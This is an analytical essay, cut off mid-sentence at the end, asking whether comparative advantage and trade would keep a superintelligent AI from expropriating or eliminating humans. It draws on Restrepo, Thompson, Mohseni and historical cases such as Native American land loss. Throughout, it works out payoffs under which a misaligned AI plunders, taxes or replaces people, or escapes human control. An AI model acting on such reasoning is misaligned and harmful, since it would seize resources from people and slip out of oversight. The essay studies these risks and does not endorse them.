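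The swap helps both countries because they give up different amounts of one good to make the other. In the time it takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, but Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hot dogs, although it makes them more slowly. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, such as Yudkowsky's price of 2, leaves both countries better off than working alone. Like the bargaining model, the theorem gives a range but doesn't determine which price the two sides will settle on.

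Both sides still gain from trade if one becomes much more productive. If Freedonia became 1,000 times faster at making both goods, making each hot dog would still mean giving up 2.25 buns, so the same swap would still save it time. But Freedonia could make everything it wanted in 94 seconds without the swap, which would save it only 3.6 seconds while still saving Sylvania five hours.

### What the theorem takes for granted

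Ricardo's theorem shows that two parties can each do at least as well by trading as by relying on their own labour and resources. It does not show whether one party could do better by robbing the other or getting rid of it.

Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. The Sylvanians have to eat during their 45 hours of work, but the example does not include the land that feeds them. The theorem also assumes that each side respects the other's property. The trade is voluntary because Sylvania could turn down a bad price and keep its hot dogs.

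Trade also requires that deals take little time and effort to make. Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person. The faster version of Freedonia would have to find a Sylvanian supplier, agree on a price and check the hot dogs in under 3.6 seconds. A standing order would let one negotiation cover many swaps, but someone would still have to check the hot dogs.

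Newman also notes that most jobs use valuable equipment or materials, and AIs may get better results from them than humans do. Suppose that a human driver saves an AI $2 of machine time a day, but is more likely to crash. If the extra risk of wrecking a $50,000 van is one in 10,000 per day, it costs the AI $5 a day on average. The AI would then lose an average of $3 a day by using the driver, even if he worked for nothing.

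### A ceiling on pay

Even when human work is useful, no employer has reason to pay more for it than the cheapest substitute costs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what this implies in an economy where AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Let α be the computing power needed to replace an hour of someone's work, and v the value that one more unit of computing power would produce elsewhere. In the long run,

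hourly pay ≤ α × v.

Suppose that replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes 3 units of computing power, and each unit could earn 50 cents in another use. The bookkeeper can then earn at most $1.50 an hour. If a better program needs only 0.3 units, that maximum falls to 15 cents.

Restrepo explains why AIs would eventually do every essential job, even if they at first left some to humans, as Freedonia leaves most of the hot dogs to Sylvania. The amount of work that AIs could do would keep growing while the amount that humans could do stayed the same, so the jobs left to humans would hold back the whole economy until AIs did them as well. In Ricardo's terms, a large enough Freedonia would go on making some of its own hot dogs, and it would never give Sylvania more than 2.25 buns for a hot dog, because it could make one itself by giving up 2.25 buns.

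Humans might keep some less essential work, such as hospitality or live performance. Restrepo shows that this work would pay less than the ceiling, since it would otherwise be worth automating. Labour's share of the economy would fall towards zero. All human brains together perform at most about 10^28 operations a second, on the estimates Restrepo uses, while the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54.

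Workers could earn a good income even if wages were a tiny share of a huge economy. Restrepo proves that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If total wages were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and do better than they did outside it. Some individuals might still earn much less than before.

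As with Sylvania in Ricardo's theorem, people do at least as well as they would on their own. But a zone without AI would need farmland and energy, and the AI economy would compete for both. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in that case, but he expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that people would receive income from the land they own, so wages and rents together would still rise. That income depends on the AI respecting their ownership.

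Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach similar conclusions with a model in which machines gradually take over more tasks. Once machines can do everything, a worker earns only what a machine earns for the same work. In one of their cases, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, reaching nearly seven times the wage in an economy with no automation, and then fall by about 85%. Workers end up earning about what they did before automation, in an economy that produces eleven times as much.

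The outlook is worse when production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Suppose machines can do every job and together do a million times as much work as humans. The model implies that wages are then about a quarter of what they would be without machines if the owners of the fixed resource receive 10% of all income, and a thousandth if they receive half. Better technology could offset this. Korinek and Suh find that automating research could make wages rise very quickly, though they expect scarce resources to limit that growth eventually. They do not combine the two effects in one model.

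A simpler example shows how someone could have a job and still starve. Suppose a machine can do a woman's work for $3 a day, so nobody will pay her more than that. The land that grows her food could earn $10 a day under solar panels, so nobody will sell her the food for less. She still has a comparative advantage in something and can find work at $3 a day. Further progress in AI could lower what she earns and raise what her food costs.

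She would be fine if she owned the field. She could eat what it grew or rent it out for solar panels.

### When land is worth more than the people on it

An AI that could take a field from its owner would not need to rent it. Stuart Armstrong makes the same point about energy in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. In his example, a person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a cat video. If the person trades the AI a video for two hamburgers, both gain. The person gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

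But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used for one. It saves 10 joules by trading, while it would gain 10,000 by stealing the person's energy.

Armstrong then supposes that the person could make 100 videos a day and that the universe will last only one day. He thinks the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one-in-50,000 chance of success. That figure seems to leave out the trade the AI would give up by trying. Trade would save it 1,000 joules over the day and a successful theft would gain it a million, so it should attempt the theft only if its chance of success is above one in 1,000.

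That is still a very low threshold. Now suppose the attempt would also use 500,000 joules of the AI's energy, win or lose, because the person would fight back. The AI would then need a 50.1% chance of success. The energy spent fighting accounts for 50 of those percentage points, and the value of trade accounts for the other 0.1. In the bargaining model, this person's safety depends almost entirely on p and cA.

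Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some guarantee of their safety, but will not make anyone safer. He doesn't think trade between countries is good evidence against this. One country is rarely better than another at everything, and certainly not by as much as a superintelligence would be better than humans. Much of a country's value is also in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would find hard to use.

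*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a more general argument, partly in reply to J. Storrs Hall's 2007 suggestion that powerful AIs would behave ethically in order to gain from trade and comparative advantage. Its model divides the universe into regions. An AI is indifferent to a region if the region's state makes no difference to its goal, but it may still want the region's resources for use elsewhere.

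Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that recovers all the resources it uses and produces more. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Suppose an AI has a plan that leaves the humans' region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the AI is indifferent to that region, it does no worse by adding a cheap lunch there, provided the lunch needs only resources the original plan leaves idle. They conclude that such an AI would trade with humans only while it gained more from trade than from taking their resources.

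The AI is the only decision-maker in this model, so human resistance can matter only by using up the AI's resources. If seizing a region permanently destroyed resources, it would not be a "cheap lunch" and the proof would not cover it. The model therefore makes the AI's motive precise, but it doesn't establish how many resources humans could make the AI use up in a seizure.

Yudkowsky gives horses as an example of workers who lost out in this way. The United States had about 20 million horses in the early 1910s and fewer than 5 million by the end of the 1950s. Horses could still pull things, and presumably still had a comparative advantage at it, but it is not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to reason the same way about the sunlight that falls on Earth.

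The comparison isn't perfect, because horses never traded with anyone. They owned nothing and could not refuse to work, so Ricardo's theorem never applied to them. Maxwell Tabarrok, who thinks AGI will not make human labour worthless, lists other differences in *What About The Horses?* (2025). He argues that engines were a nearly perfect substitute for horses, while AIs and humans have different strengths. Humans can also use new technology to become more productive, and they will own the AIs and spend some of the profits on one another's services. The point about ownership would not hold for a superintelligence that had escaped its owners' control.

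Native Americans are a closer comparison in one respect, because they had land and a great deal to sell. Europeans bought furs and deerskins from them for a long time, and Massachusetts once accepted wampum, their shell beads, as legal currency. Both sides gained from this trade, but the colonists and their descendants took most of the land. Yudkowsky's explanation is that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. A conqueror may instead leave people where they are and tax them, if that is more profitable than driving them out.

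### Replacing humans with better partners

An AI might want someone else to do its less valuable work, however capable it became. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reply that the AI could eliminate humans and trade with a better partner instead. Humans already clear species of little economic value to make room for more humans.

In Yudkowsky's example, trade with Sylvania saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could replace the Sylvanians with machines that supplied 30 hot dogs without taking buns in exchange, it would save all 18 hours it used to spend on hot dogs. If it expected to want hot dogs many times, it could put many hours into getting rid of the Sylvanians and building the machines and still save time overall.

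An AI might be in much the same position. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AIs to be cheap to copy once they exist, while a human worker takes about 20 years to raise and train. An AI that wanted a trading partner with different skills could build one to its own specification and house it on land that humans now use.

An early AI would depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, so killing them would shut down the machines it needed. Trade might therefore protect people quite well at first. But each robot factory would reduce the AI's need to trade for human labour, and would probably also improve the AI's chance of winning a war.

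### Noah Smith's case for well-paid humans

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will keep well-paid jobs, because AI needs computing power and people do not. Computing power will always be limited, so someone has to decide what to use it for.

Smith imagines an AI that creates $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor creates $200. But the same computing power would create $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it to see the patient would give up an extra $1,000, so the human doctor gets the job despite creating a fifth as much value.

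He doesn't think cheap computing power would change this. More AI would make society richer, and a richer society would want more from AI, so the value of its best uses would keep rising. Restrepo's model supports this only in part. When the supply of computing power limits automation, v falls and eventually levels off as that supply grows. Pay could keep rising in the long run only if research kept making each unit of computing power more productive.

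The doctor's job therefore depends on how valuable the AI's other work is. If computing power became so plentiful that its next-best use was worth only $500, an AI that saw the patient would create $500 more than it gave up. The human doctor would add only $200, so the AI would take the appointment.

Smith makes an exception for resources that both humans and AIs need. He thinks horses lost out because they competed with machines for land in cities and for people's time and care, even as their feed became cheaper. Humans and AIs compete for energy. If energy were the only limit on computing power, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. Smith cites India in the late 1800s, where growing cash crops for distant buyers may have worsened a famine that killed millions.

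Smith had two reasons to think this unlikely. First, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have not changed much over the long run, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of computing power. Second, governments would step in before people starved, either by restricting AI's use of energy or by taxing its owners. When he reposted the essay two years later, he put more weight on the exception. He wrote that the real economic danger was that AI would use up land and energy, and he called for some legal limit on how much data centres could use.

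Newman objects that this is a different argument, because Smith begins with an economic principle that is supposed to keep people in work and ends up relying on governments not to let them starve. That may be reasonable while governments can control data centres, but a misaligned superintelligence would be under no pressure to obey a law that nobody could enforce. Smith also assumes that humans own the AIs and receive the profits, and he treats the possibility that AIs will demand to own themselves as a separate worry, so his argument is mainly about an economy that humans still run.

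### The debate over Séb Krier's tool

In 2025 Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published an online tool that divides work between humans and AIs. In the tool, the two groups together produce the most when humans do some of the work, even if the AIs are far better at everything. At its most advanced settings, the AIs do research while the humans make furniture and crafts and give therapy.

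Critics objected that the comparative advantage argument assumes a fixed number of AIs, although companies are building more as fast as they can. They also doubted that a superintelligence would want handmade furniture or therapy. If humans made nothing it wanted, they would have nothing to sell it, however good they were at making things for one another.

Others replied that the critics had read too much into a teaching aid. Krier himself had written that comparative advantage would not be enough for people to flourish, and that they would also have to rely on other mechanisms. The theorem is a sensible reply to the claim that better AI will leave people with nothing useful to do. But even its defenders pointed out that it determines who should do which job, not how much the job pays.

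The furniture and therapy may also matter because people could go on selling them to one another even if no AI ever bought any. Like the workers in Restrepo's zone without AI, these people would still need enough land and energy to live on.

### Why people do not trade with ants

Grace responds to the objection that humans do not trade with ants by arguing that this is because humans cannot communicate with them, not because ants are weak or have nothing to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, keep other insects off crops, or carry glue into small cracks. Humans can't force ants to do this work and can only kill the ants and take their crumbs.

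Grace estimates that ants would also be cheap to hire. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so $5 a day might be enough to hire them. A colony that strips a small animal carcass in three weeks carries off about 70 grams a day. That is probably more than the crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the ants could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

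An AI could communicate with humans, so this obstacle would not arise. It might have many ideas humans could never understand, but Grace doubts that this would prevent useful deals. People would gain a lot if ants could understand even an offer to be spared in exchange for moving elsewhere.

Paying ants to leave is less friendly than paying them to clean a floor. They would leave only because the householder could kill them, so the deal would be a coerced settlement rather than a voluntary trade. How much they could get would depend on the cost of removing them by force. If poison cost $4, a householder who cared nothing for ants would not pay them $5 to go.

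Cleaning pipes is a better example of trade, because ants can do it and people can't. Grace concedes that humans may eventually have no such skill to offer, since AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do. Humans would then be less useful to AIs than ants could be to humans if ants and humans could talk. But she notes that AIs may become very powerful well before then, and she expects people to remain useful in various small ways for a while.

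## Why a stronger party might tax or buy instead of plundering

An AI may find human work useful and still have no reason to pay for it. In his paper on superintelligence, revised in June 2026, Thompson asks when such an AI would take less than everything. In his example, an AI needs humans' zinc to make paperclips, and stealing the zinc is cheaper than buying it. He starts with humans who can punish a thief, then removes their defences one at a time.

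Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) includes a simpler model in which nothing restrains the AI. Any agent can take everything from a weaker one, so an AI that is stronger than everyone else and always benefits from more resources ends up with all of them. But the model assumes a fixed stock of resources that nobody has to produce, so the AI loses nothing by leaving people destitute. Thompson's results depend on people having to produce what the AI wants.

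### When humans can punish theft

In Thompson's first case, governments are still strong enough to punish the AI. They can fine it, cut off its internet access, limit its electricity and computing power, or keep a bond it posted for good behaviour. Suppose the AI gains 3 by buying zinc and 10 by stealing it, but loses 5 if humans take the zinc back and punish it. Then it will steal only if it expects to go unpunished.

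Humans punish a theft if they would lose more by letting it go. If they would lose 8 by letting it go and 6 by punishing it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they would lose 9 by punishing it, the AI steals. Thompson concludes that people may tolerate some theft by AIs, just as they tolerate some crime because perfect policing would be too expensive. The humans in his account consider only the current theft. A government that expected more thefts might accept the loss of 9 to deter them.

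This protects people only from a moderately powerful AI. If the AI can evade or undo any punishment, and the two sides will never meet again, it always steals.

### When humans can move to a rival

Next, Thompson supposes that several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and that no government can punish them. Each AI can rob the people in its territory but can't rob the other AIs. The game now repeats indefinitely. If an AI plunders its people, some of them move to a rival's territory for good and take part of their productive capacity with them.

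The local AI might therefore skim, competing with other AIs for people by taking little enough that they stay. Suppose plundering is worth 10 to it in the first year and 1 in every later year, while skimming is worth 4 every year. It skims if it cares enough about later years. It never trades, because Thompson assumes it gains less from buying zinc at the market price than from skimming, or even from what it could still take after people had fled.

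People gain from being able to leave for a rival AI only if the rival would take less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might be kinder or have less use for zinc. If the AIs agreed to treat newcomers equally badly, leaving would be pointless.

People must also be able to take something valuable with them, such as an engineer's skills. They can't take a zinc mine. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, points out that weak parties can boycott a strong one if they can move and it cannot. If the strong party can move, it can follow them and rob them again. An AI that can copy itself to another data centre is probably more mobile than the people it rules.

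### When one AI rules alone

In the third case, humans cannot leave and have no decisions left to make. The AI can plunder them or tax them. If it takes everything, they have little reason to produce more and may no longer have the means. A tax leaves them enough to make work worthwhile.

Let γ again be the AI's discount factor, the value it now puts on receiving 1 a year later. It prefers taxing if

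γ × (first-year plunder − later plunder) ≥ first-year plunder − tax.

With the same numbers as before, plunder is worth 10 at first and 1 afterwards, and the tax is worth 4. The condition becomes

γ × (10 − 1) ≥ 10 − 4,

so γ must be at least two-thirds. If γ is 0.9, taxing is worth 40 in total and plundering is worth 19. If γ is 0.5, taxing is worth only 8 and plundering is worth 11. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims or plunders.

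The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about human rulers in 1993. A roving bandit takes everything because the next bandit would take whatever he left. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out can earn more by taxing people, as long as he is patient and expects to stay in power. One of Olson's examples was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose army suppressed roving bandits. Most people under his rule apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

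The tax could be heavy, since the AI would raise it until the loss of output outweighed the extra revenue. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, and expects a patient AI to feed, educate and treat its slaves if that raised their output over the long run. He also suggests that the AI might commit to a fixed tax rate or a cap on its share, because people who expected to keep more would invest more. They would have reason to believe such a promise as long as the AI still wanted the investment.

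Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But its γ also depends on what it can do with the zinc now. An AI that could double its resources every year by investing them would value a tonne today as much as two tonnes next year. Its effective γ would be 0.5, so it would plunder even if it didn't mind waiting. In this example it would tax only if its investments grew by less than 50% a year. An AI that feared losing power would also discount later years. If it expected a 40% chance each year of being overthrown or replaced, its γ could be at most 0.6.

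For this reason, Thompson warns against trying to make AIs safe by making them care only about the near future. If such an AI gained power, it would plunder, but it would also have less reason to seek power. In Saklakov's model of shutdown, a less patient AI was willing to give up much less to take over.

### Goods that do not exist yet

Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many other AIs have equally weak claims to the same zinc. It has no reason to leave anything for later, so if people have built up a large stock, it takes all of it. People therefore produce only what they need for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance.

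Suppose that stealing a large stock is worth 10 to the AI, buying zinc is worth 6, and ignoring humans and doing something else is worth 3. Stealing the little that people keep for themselves is worth only 1. If the AI pays in advance, it has to wait for delivery, so it multiplies the 6 by a discount factor, β. It pays if

β × 6 ≥ 3,

which means that β must be at least 0.5. A less patient AI leaves humans alone, and they live on what they make for themselves. In the model, humans always deliver what they have promised, because otherwise the AI would come back and take what they had.

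Thompson presents each case as worse for humans than the one before, but humans get the highest payoff in his ranking when a patient AI buys on credit, the same payoff they get when governments can punish theft. This happens only because he changes the AI's payoffs. Buying is now worth more to the AI than the leftovers after plunder, whereas it was worth less when the AI could skim or tax. If it were still worth less, the AI would take the leftovers and offer no credit.

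The idea comes from Leeson's study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. Villagers could get guns only from the caravans, most villages had no defences, and a caravan could disappear with whatever it stole. Yet by the end of the century, legal exports from these producers through Angola were worth nearly $4 million a year.

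Leeson used the reports of about 20 European travellers, which describe traders who paid in advance and then waited months or years for the goods. Villagers left rubber and wax in the forest until someone had paid for them. They took payment in alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which they mostly used up before the trader returned. A trader who was still owed goods also had reason to protect the village from other caravans.

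Villages whose wealth was in livestock and slaves had more to lose, because they could not leave that wealth in the forest. They charged traders tribute before doing business. The tribute did not stop a caravan that had come to rob them, but payments from peaceful traders helped to cover the losses from robbery.

Travellers rarely mentioned such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important export, but often mentioned it in the second half. Leeson takes this as evidence that credit protected people who sold ivory, rubber and wax, but did little to protect people from traders who wanted slaves. The evidence is suggestive, but traders might also have offered credit because rubber takes a long time to collect. Credit could also lead to violence. A trader called Hassani seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not repay him.

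A superintelligence might want land, sunlight and metal, which already exist. Unlike a caravan, it could also stay and force people to work, which Thompson's one-chance game rules out. Credit guarantees sellers a good price only if buyers compete. Some villagers saw so many traders that they charged more than travellers could afford, but Leeson thinks a caravan with no competitors could have paid barely more than subsistence. A single AI might also pay that little.

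### When machines make better use of the land

Thompson's AI taxes people when the tax is worth more than what it could get from the same place after plundering it. He defends this with comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than humans at making zinc, it might prefer to use its computing power to design nanomachines and leave the zinc to humans. But cheaper computing power reduces the most that human work can be worth, and a superintelligence could put machines on plundered land instead of leaving it idle.

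The table keeps the first year's plunder at 10 and the tax at 4, and changes what the AI gets from the land in later years.

| Yearly yield after plunder | Lowest γ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | none |

If machines yield 6 a year, taxing is worthwhile only if γ is at least 1.5. A discount factor is always below 1, so taxing isn't worthwhile however patient the stronger party is.

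The AI could gain by replacing people with machines that produce less, if the machines' upkeep were low enough. In this example humans make 10, pay 4 in tax and live on the other 6. Machines that made 8 and used 2 for power and repairs would leave the AI with 6 instead of 4.

Suppose building the machines costs 20 in the first year, so that plundering and replacing humans gives the AI a net loss of 10 that year and a gain of 6 in every later year. The AI would keep taxing humans if γ were below 0.875 and replace them if γ were higher. Patience now makes the AI more inclined to replace humans, because a patient AI cares more about the extra 2 it would get every year once the machines were running.

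Thompson argues that the worst outcome happens only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This is true only while people are worth more to the AI than whatever could replace them. He also assumes that the payoffs never change, but an AI could tax people for ten years while it built robots, and then take the land.

### Paying an AI that needs nothing

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in humans' resources. It would have little reason to rob people but might still harm them, for example by polluting the air. He suggests humans could bribe it to stop. This follows the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people can sometimes settle such conflicts by paying each other, if agreements are cheap enough to make and enforce. Thompson adds that humans have more reason to find a way to pay when the harm is greater.

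But people who want to pay more may still have nothing to pay with. If cleaner air would cost the AI 5 a year, humans have to offer something worth at least 5 to it. An AI that needs nothing has no use for their money or zinc, and if it did want something they owned, it could take it. They would have to offer something it could not seize, such as work they had not yet done, and that work may not be worth anything to it. An AI that accepted bribes would also have reason to threaten more pollution.

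Bribery is even less likely to work on an AI that wants the land people live on but has no use for their work. The AI could not profit from taxing them, and they would have to offer it more than the land was worth.

### Treaties and battles in North America

Similarly, settlers in North America often wanted Native American land and had their own people to farm it. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, used economics to explain when settlers bought the land and when they fought for it. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, applied their model to wars between tribes. Unlike Fearon's model, Anderson and McChesney's counts the resources used up in negotiating as well as the losses from fighting. The gain from making a deal shrinks if either side can fight with smaller losses, if negotiating becomes harder, or if the land becomes more valuable to the side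 that would win it.

According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties between the United States and Native American tribes far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. The number of battles soared after the Civil War, and Congress ended treaty-making with the tribes in 1871. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the turning point earlier, at about 1830.

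Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the growth of a standing army. Settlers who had to fight for themselves or rely on a local militia had good reason to negotiate. The army let them pass the cost of fighting on to taxpayers, and its officers could advance their careers through war. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* gives a second reason from the same theory. Land was harder to buy from the nomadic peoples of the Plains because land rights were less clear among them than among the farming nations further east.

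The army's role is disputed. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* uses the same research to blame the federal government for most of the violence in the West. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) rejects that account outright. Soldiers also forced the Cherokee out of Georgia in the 1830s, before the Mexican War or the Civil War enlarged the army.

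The removal of the Cherokee also shows why a treaty is not always evidence of trade. A group of Cherokee had signed a treaty agreeing to leave, but Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), explain that it was invalid under both Cherokee and American law. They place treaties on a spectrum from free exchange to theft. Counting battles also misses coercion that took place before negotiations began, the subject of *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020).

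In the 1790s Native nations were strong enough that the federal government found it cheaper to buy their land than to seize it. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that a war to protect a few intruders' settlements would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. After the War of 1812 the population balance shifted towards the settlers, and the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes a buyer's market in which officials often obtained consent through fraud and duress.

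The terms of agreements with American Indians grew harsher as American power increased. Spirling's *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012) measures the harshness of the language in agreements from 1784 to 1911. It attributes the harsher terms mainly to the growing economic and military power of the United States, and finds that changes in how the government made treaties had little effect. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. By the twentieth century it had paid about $800 million in total, according to the Independent Institute.

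In 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California signed treaties giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Senator Weller of California explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole US Army could not keep miners out once it was profitable to dig there.

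This record fits the bargaining model well, but it gives less reason to hope that a strong party will preserve the people it could tax. Settlers who could farm or mine the land themselves did not need its owners to stay.

### Garett Jones and the example of Mexico

Jones starts from the fact that the powerful already trade with the powerless. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, for example, but buys from it instead. If trade is so useful and war so costly, he asks, why would an even larger difference in power change this?

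*AGI & War* replies that people are currently the most valuable thing in Mexico and would be hard for an invader to control. The land and minerals alone would not justify an invasion. Once AGI drove down the value of their work, people would live mainly on income from property, which is much easier to steal than labour. An invader could kill the population, run copies of its own AIs there, and still get the goods it used to import.

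This explains why Jones's examples may not apply to a superintelligence, but it doesn't fully explain peace today. Some small countries depend on oil, which an invader could pump without their people's help. Iraq seized one of these countries, Kuwait, in 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out. Such protection could continue after human labour lost its value, but only if someone could still defeat the aggressor.

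The reply in *AGI & War* also applies to human governments. Once AGI made people cheap to replace, a government whose AIs obeyed it completely would have more to gain from taking its neighbours' land.

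## What protects humans once the AI does not need them

Thompson's patient ruler leaves people enough to live on because it can tax their work. That reason disappears once machines do the work better. Mohseni models an AI that gradually stops needing humans, and asks what would keep people at least as well off as they were before AI. This is a higher standard than survival, since living standards could fall by a third and people could still live long lives.

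### What the AI would pay for human help

The model starts with one unit of resources. Humans get a share x of it, and their welfare is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their welfare is about 0.63. If AI raises s to 10, they reach 0.63 with only a tenth of the resources. Let h be the share they need to be as well off as before, which here is 1/s.

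The AI turns the rest into whatever it wants, such as paperclips. Its capability, κ, is the number it could make with all the resources and human help. Without that help, it makes only a fraction θ of that number. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. It ranges from 0, where the AI can make nothing alone, to 1, where it loses nothing if humans stop working.

Suppose that the AI does not care about humans at all. If it breaks with them, it makes κθ paperclips, minus whatever damage they do. Let cA be that damage as a fraction of κ. If it instead gives humans a share x that keeps them working, it makes κ(1 − x). It prefers the deal if

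κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − cA), which is the same as x < 1 − θ + cA.

Humans can therefore end up better off than before AI only if

h < 1 − θ + cA.

The share humans need must be smaller than the AI's dependence on them, 1 − θ, plus the loss they can inflict on it. This limit closely resembles the limit on what humans could keep under threat of war, 1 − p + cA, except that the AI's independence, θ, replaces its chance of winning, p.

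The table shows some invented cases in which AI has made resources ten times as productive, so that humans need a tenth.

| AI's independence (θ) | Cost humans can impose (cA) | Most the AI would leave them | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | yes |
| 0.89 | 0 | 11% | yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5% | no |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 13% | yes |
| 1 | 0.08 | 8% | no |
| 1 | 0.12 | 12% | yes |

If humans cannot do damage, exchange can protect them only until the AI is 90% independent. In the last row, the AI pays them only to avoid damage. Mohseni does not consider this mutually beneficial, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

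Capability, κ, drops out of the condition because what the AI gains from human help and what it can make alone grow in the same proportion. But higher capability still matters because it shrinks cA. Suppose humans can destroy two units of output. That is 20% of what the AI can make if κ is 10, but only 2% if κ is 100. If the AI is fully independent and humans need a tenth, the threat is large enough when κ is 10 but not when it is 100.

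The condition shows only that a good deal is possible. An AI with enough bargaining power would give humans just enough resources to keep them working, if a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with even less. If 5% of resources is enough and s is 10, their welfare is about 0.39, or 62% of what it was before AI. In Mohseni's main illustration, humans need a third of the resources to maintain their old welfare, so exchange could in principle protect them until the AI was two-thirds independent. But their welfare falls below its old level when the AI is about 34% independent, because its bargaining power also grows. AIs competing for human partners could raise the humans' share, but never above 1 − θ.

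### How much AI depends on people in late 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has listed what AIs would have to do to keep multiplying if every human died. They would need to repair power stations and buildings, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centres. In January 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, that AIs clearly could not do this yet.

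Data centres still rely on human builders. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reported in September 2026 that 58% of construction firms surveyed said data centres were increasing competition for workers. Data-centre jobs paid about 32% more than other construction work, according to a company that matches tradespeople with contractors. In November, electricians in Abilene, Texas, were moving to sites that paid at least triple, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). Some of this demand may be temporary, because data centres need far fewer workers to run than to build, according to Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*.

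In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how long AIs will depend on humans. Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance that they will be within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee doubts robots will soon match human hands or work for years without expensive repairs. He once expected small pavement delivery robots to be everywhere soon, but six years later they were not. Factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on this kind of work because automating it would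 be profitable. She also thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do, and that superintelligent AIs might invent tiny self-replicating machines and so need few ordinary robots.

AIs could be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense without being fully independent of humans. AIs that could rebuild themselves without people might still produce twice as much with them. Then θ would be 0.5, and humans who needed a tenth of the resources could still bargain for that share.

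But AIs could gain control while they still depended on people. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and humans wear cameras and get instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this might be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. He estimates that the AI would need tens of millions of people, so even then it might not need most of humanity.

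Those workers might not be able to demand much either. Mohseni proves that if the AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, competition between them drives the price down until each group gets no more than it would without a deal. To get more, the groups have to act together or supply something nobody else can. The electricians in Abilene earn more because they are scarce, and they are bargaining with companies that own AIs, not with the AIs themselves.

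In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls chips and their supply chain. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is about 92% independent, even if the AI cares nothing for anyone. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must care a great deal when it is only 50% independent. The gap arises because the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose if bargaining breaks down. If they matched the elite on both, they would need no care from the AI at 50% independence.

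### How much the AI would have to care

An AI might leave humans a decent share because it values their welfare. In the model, its payoff is

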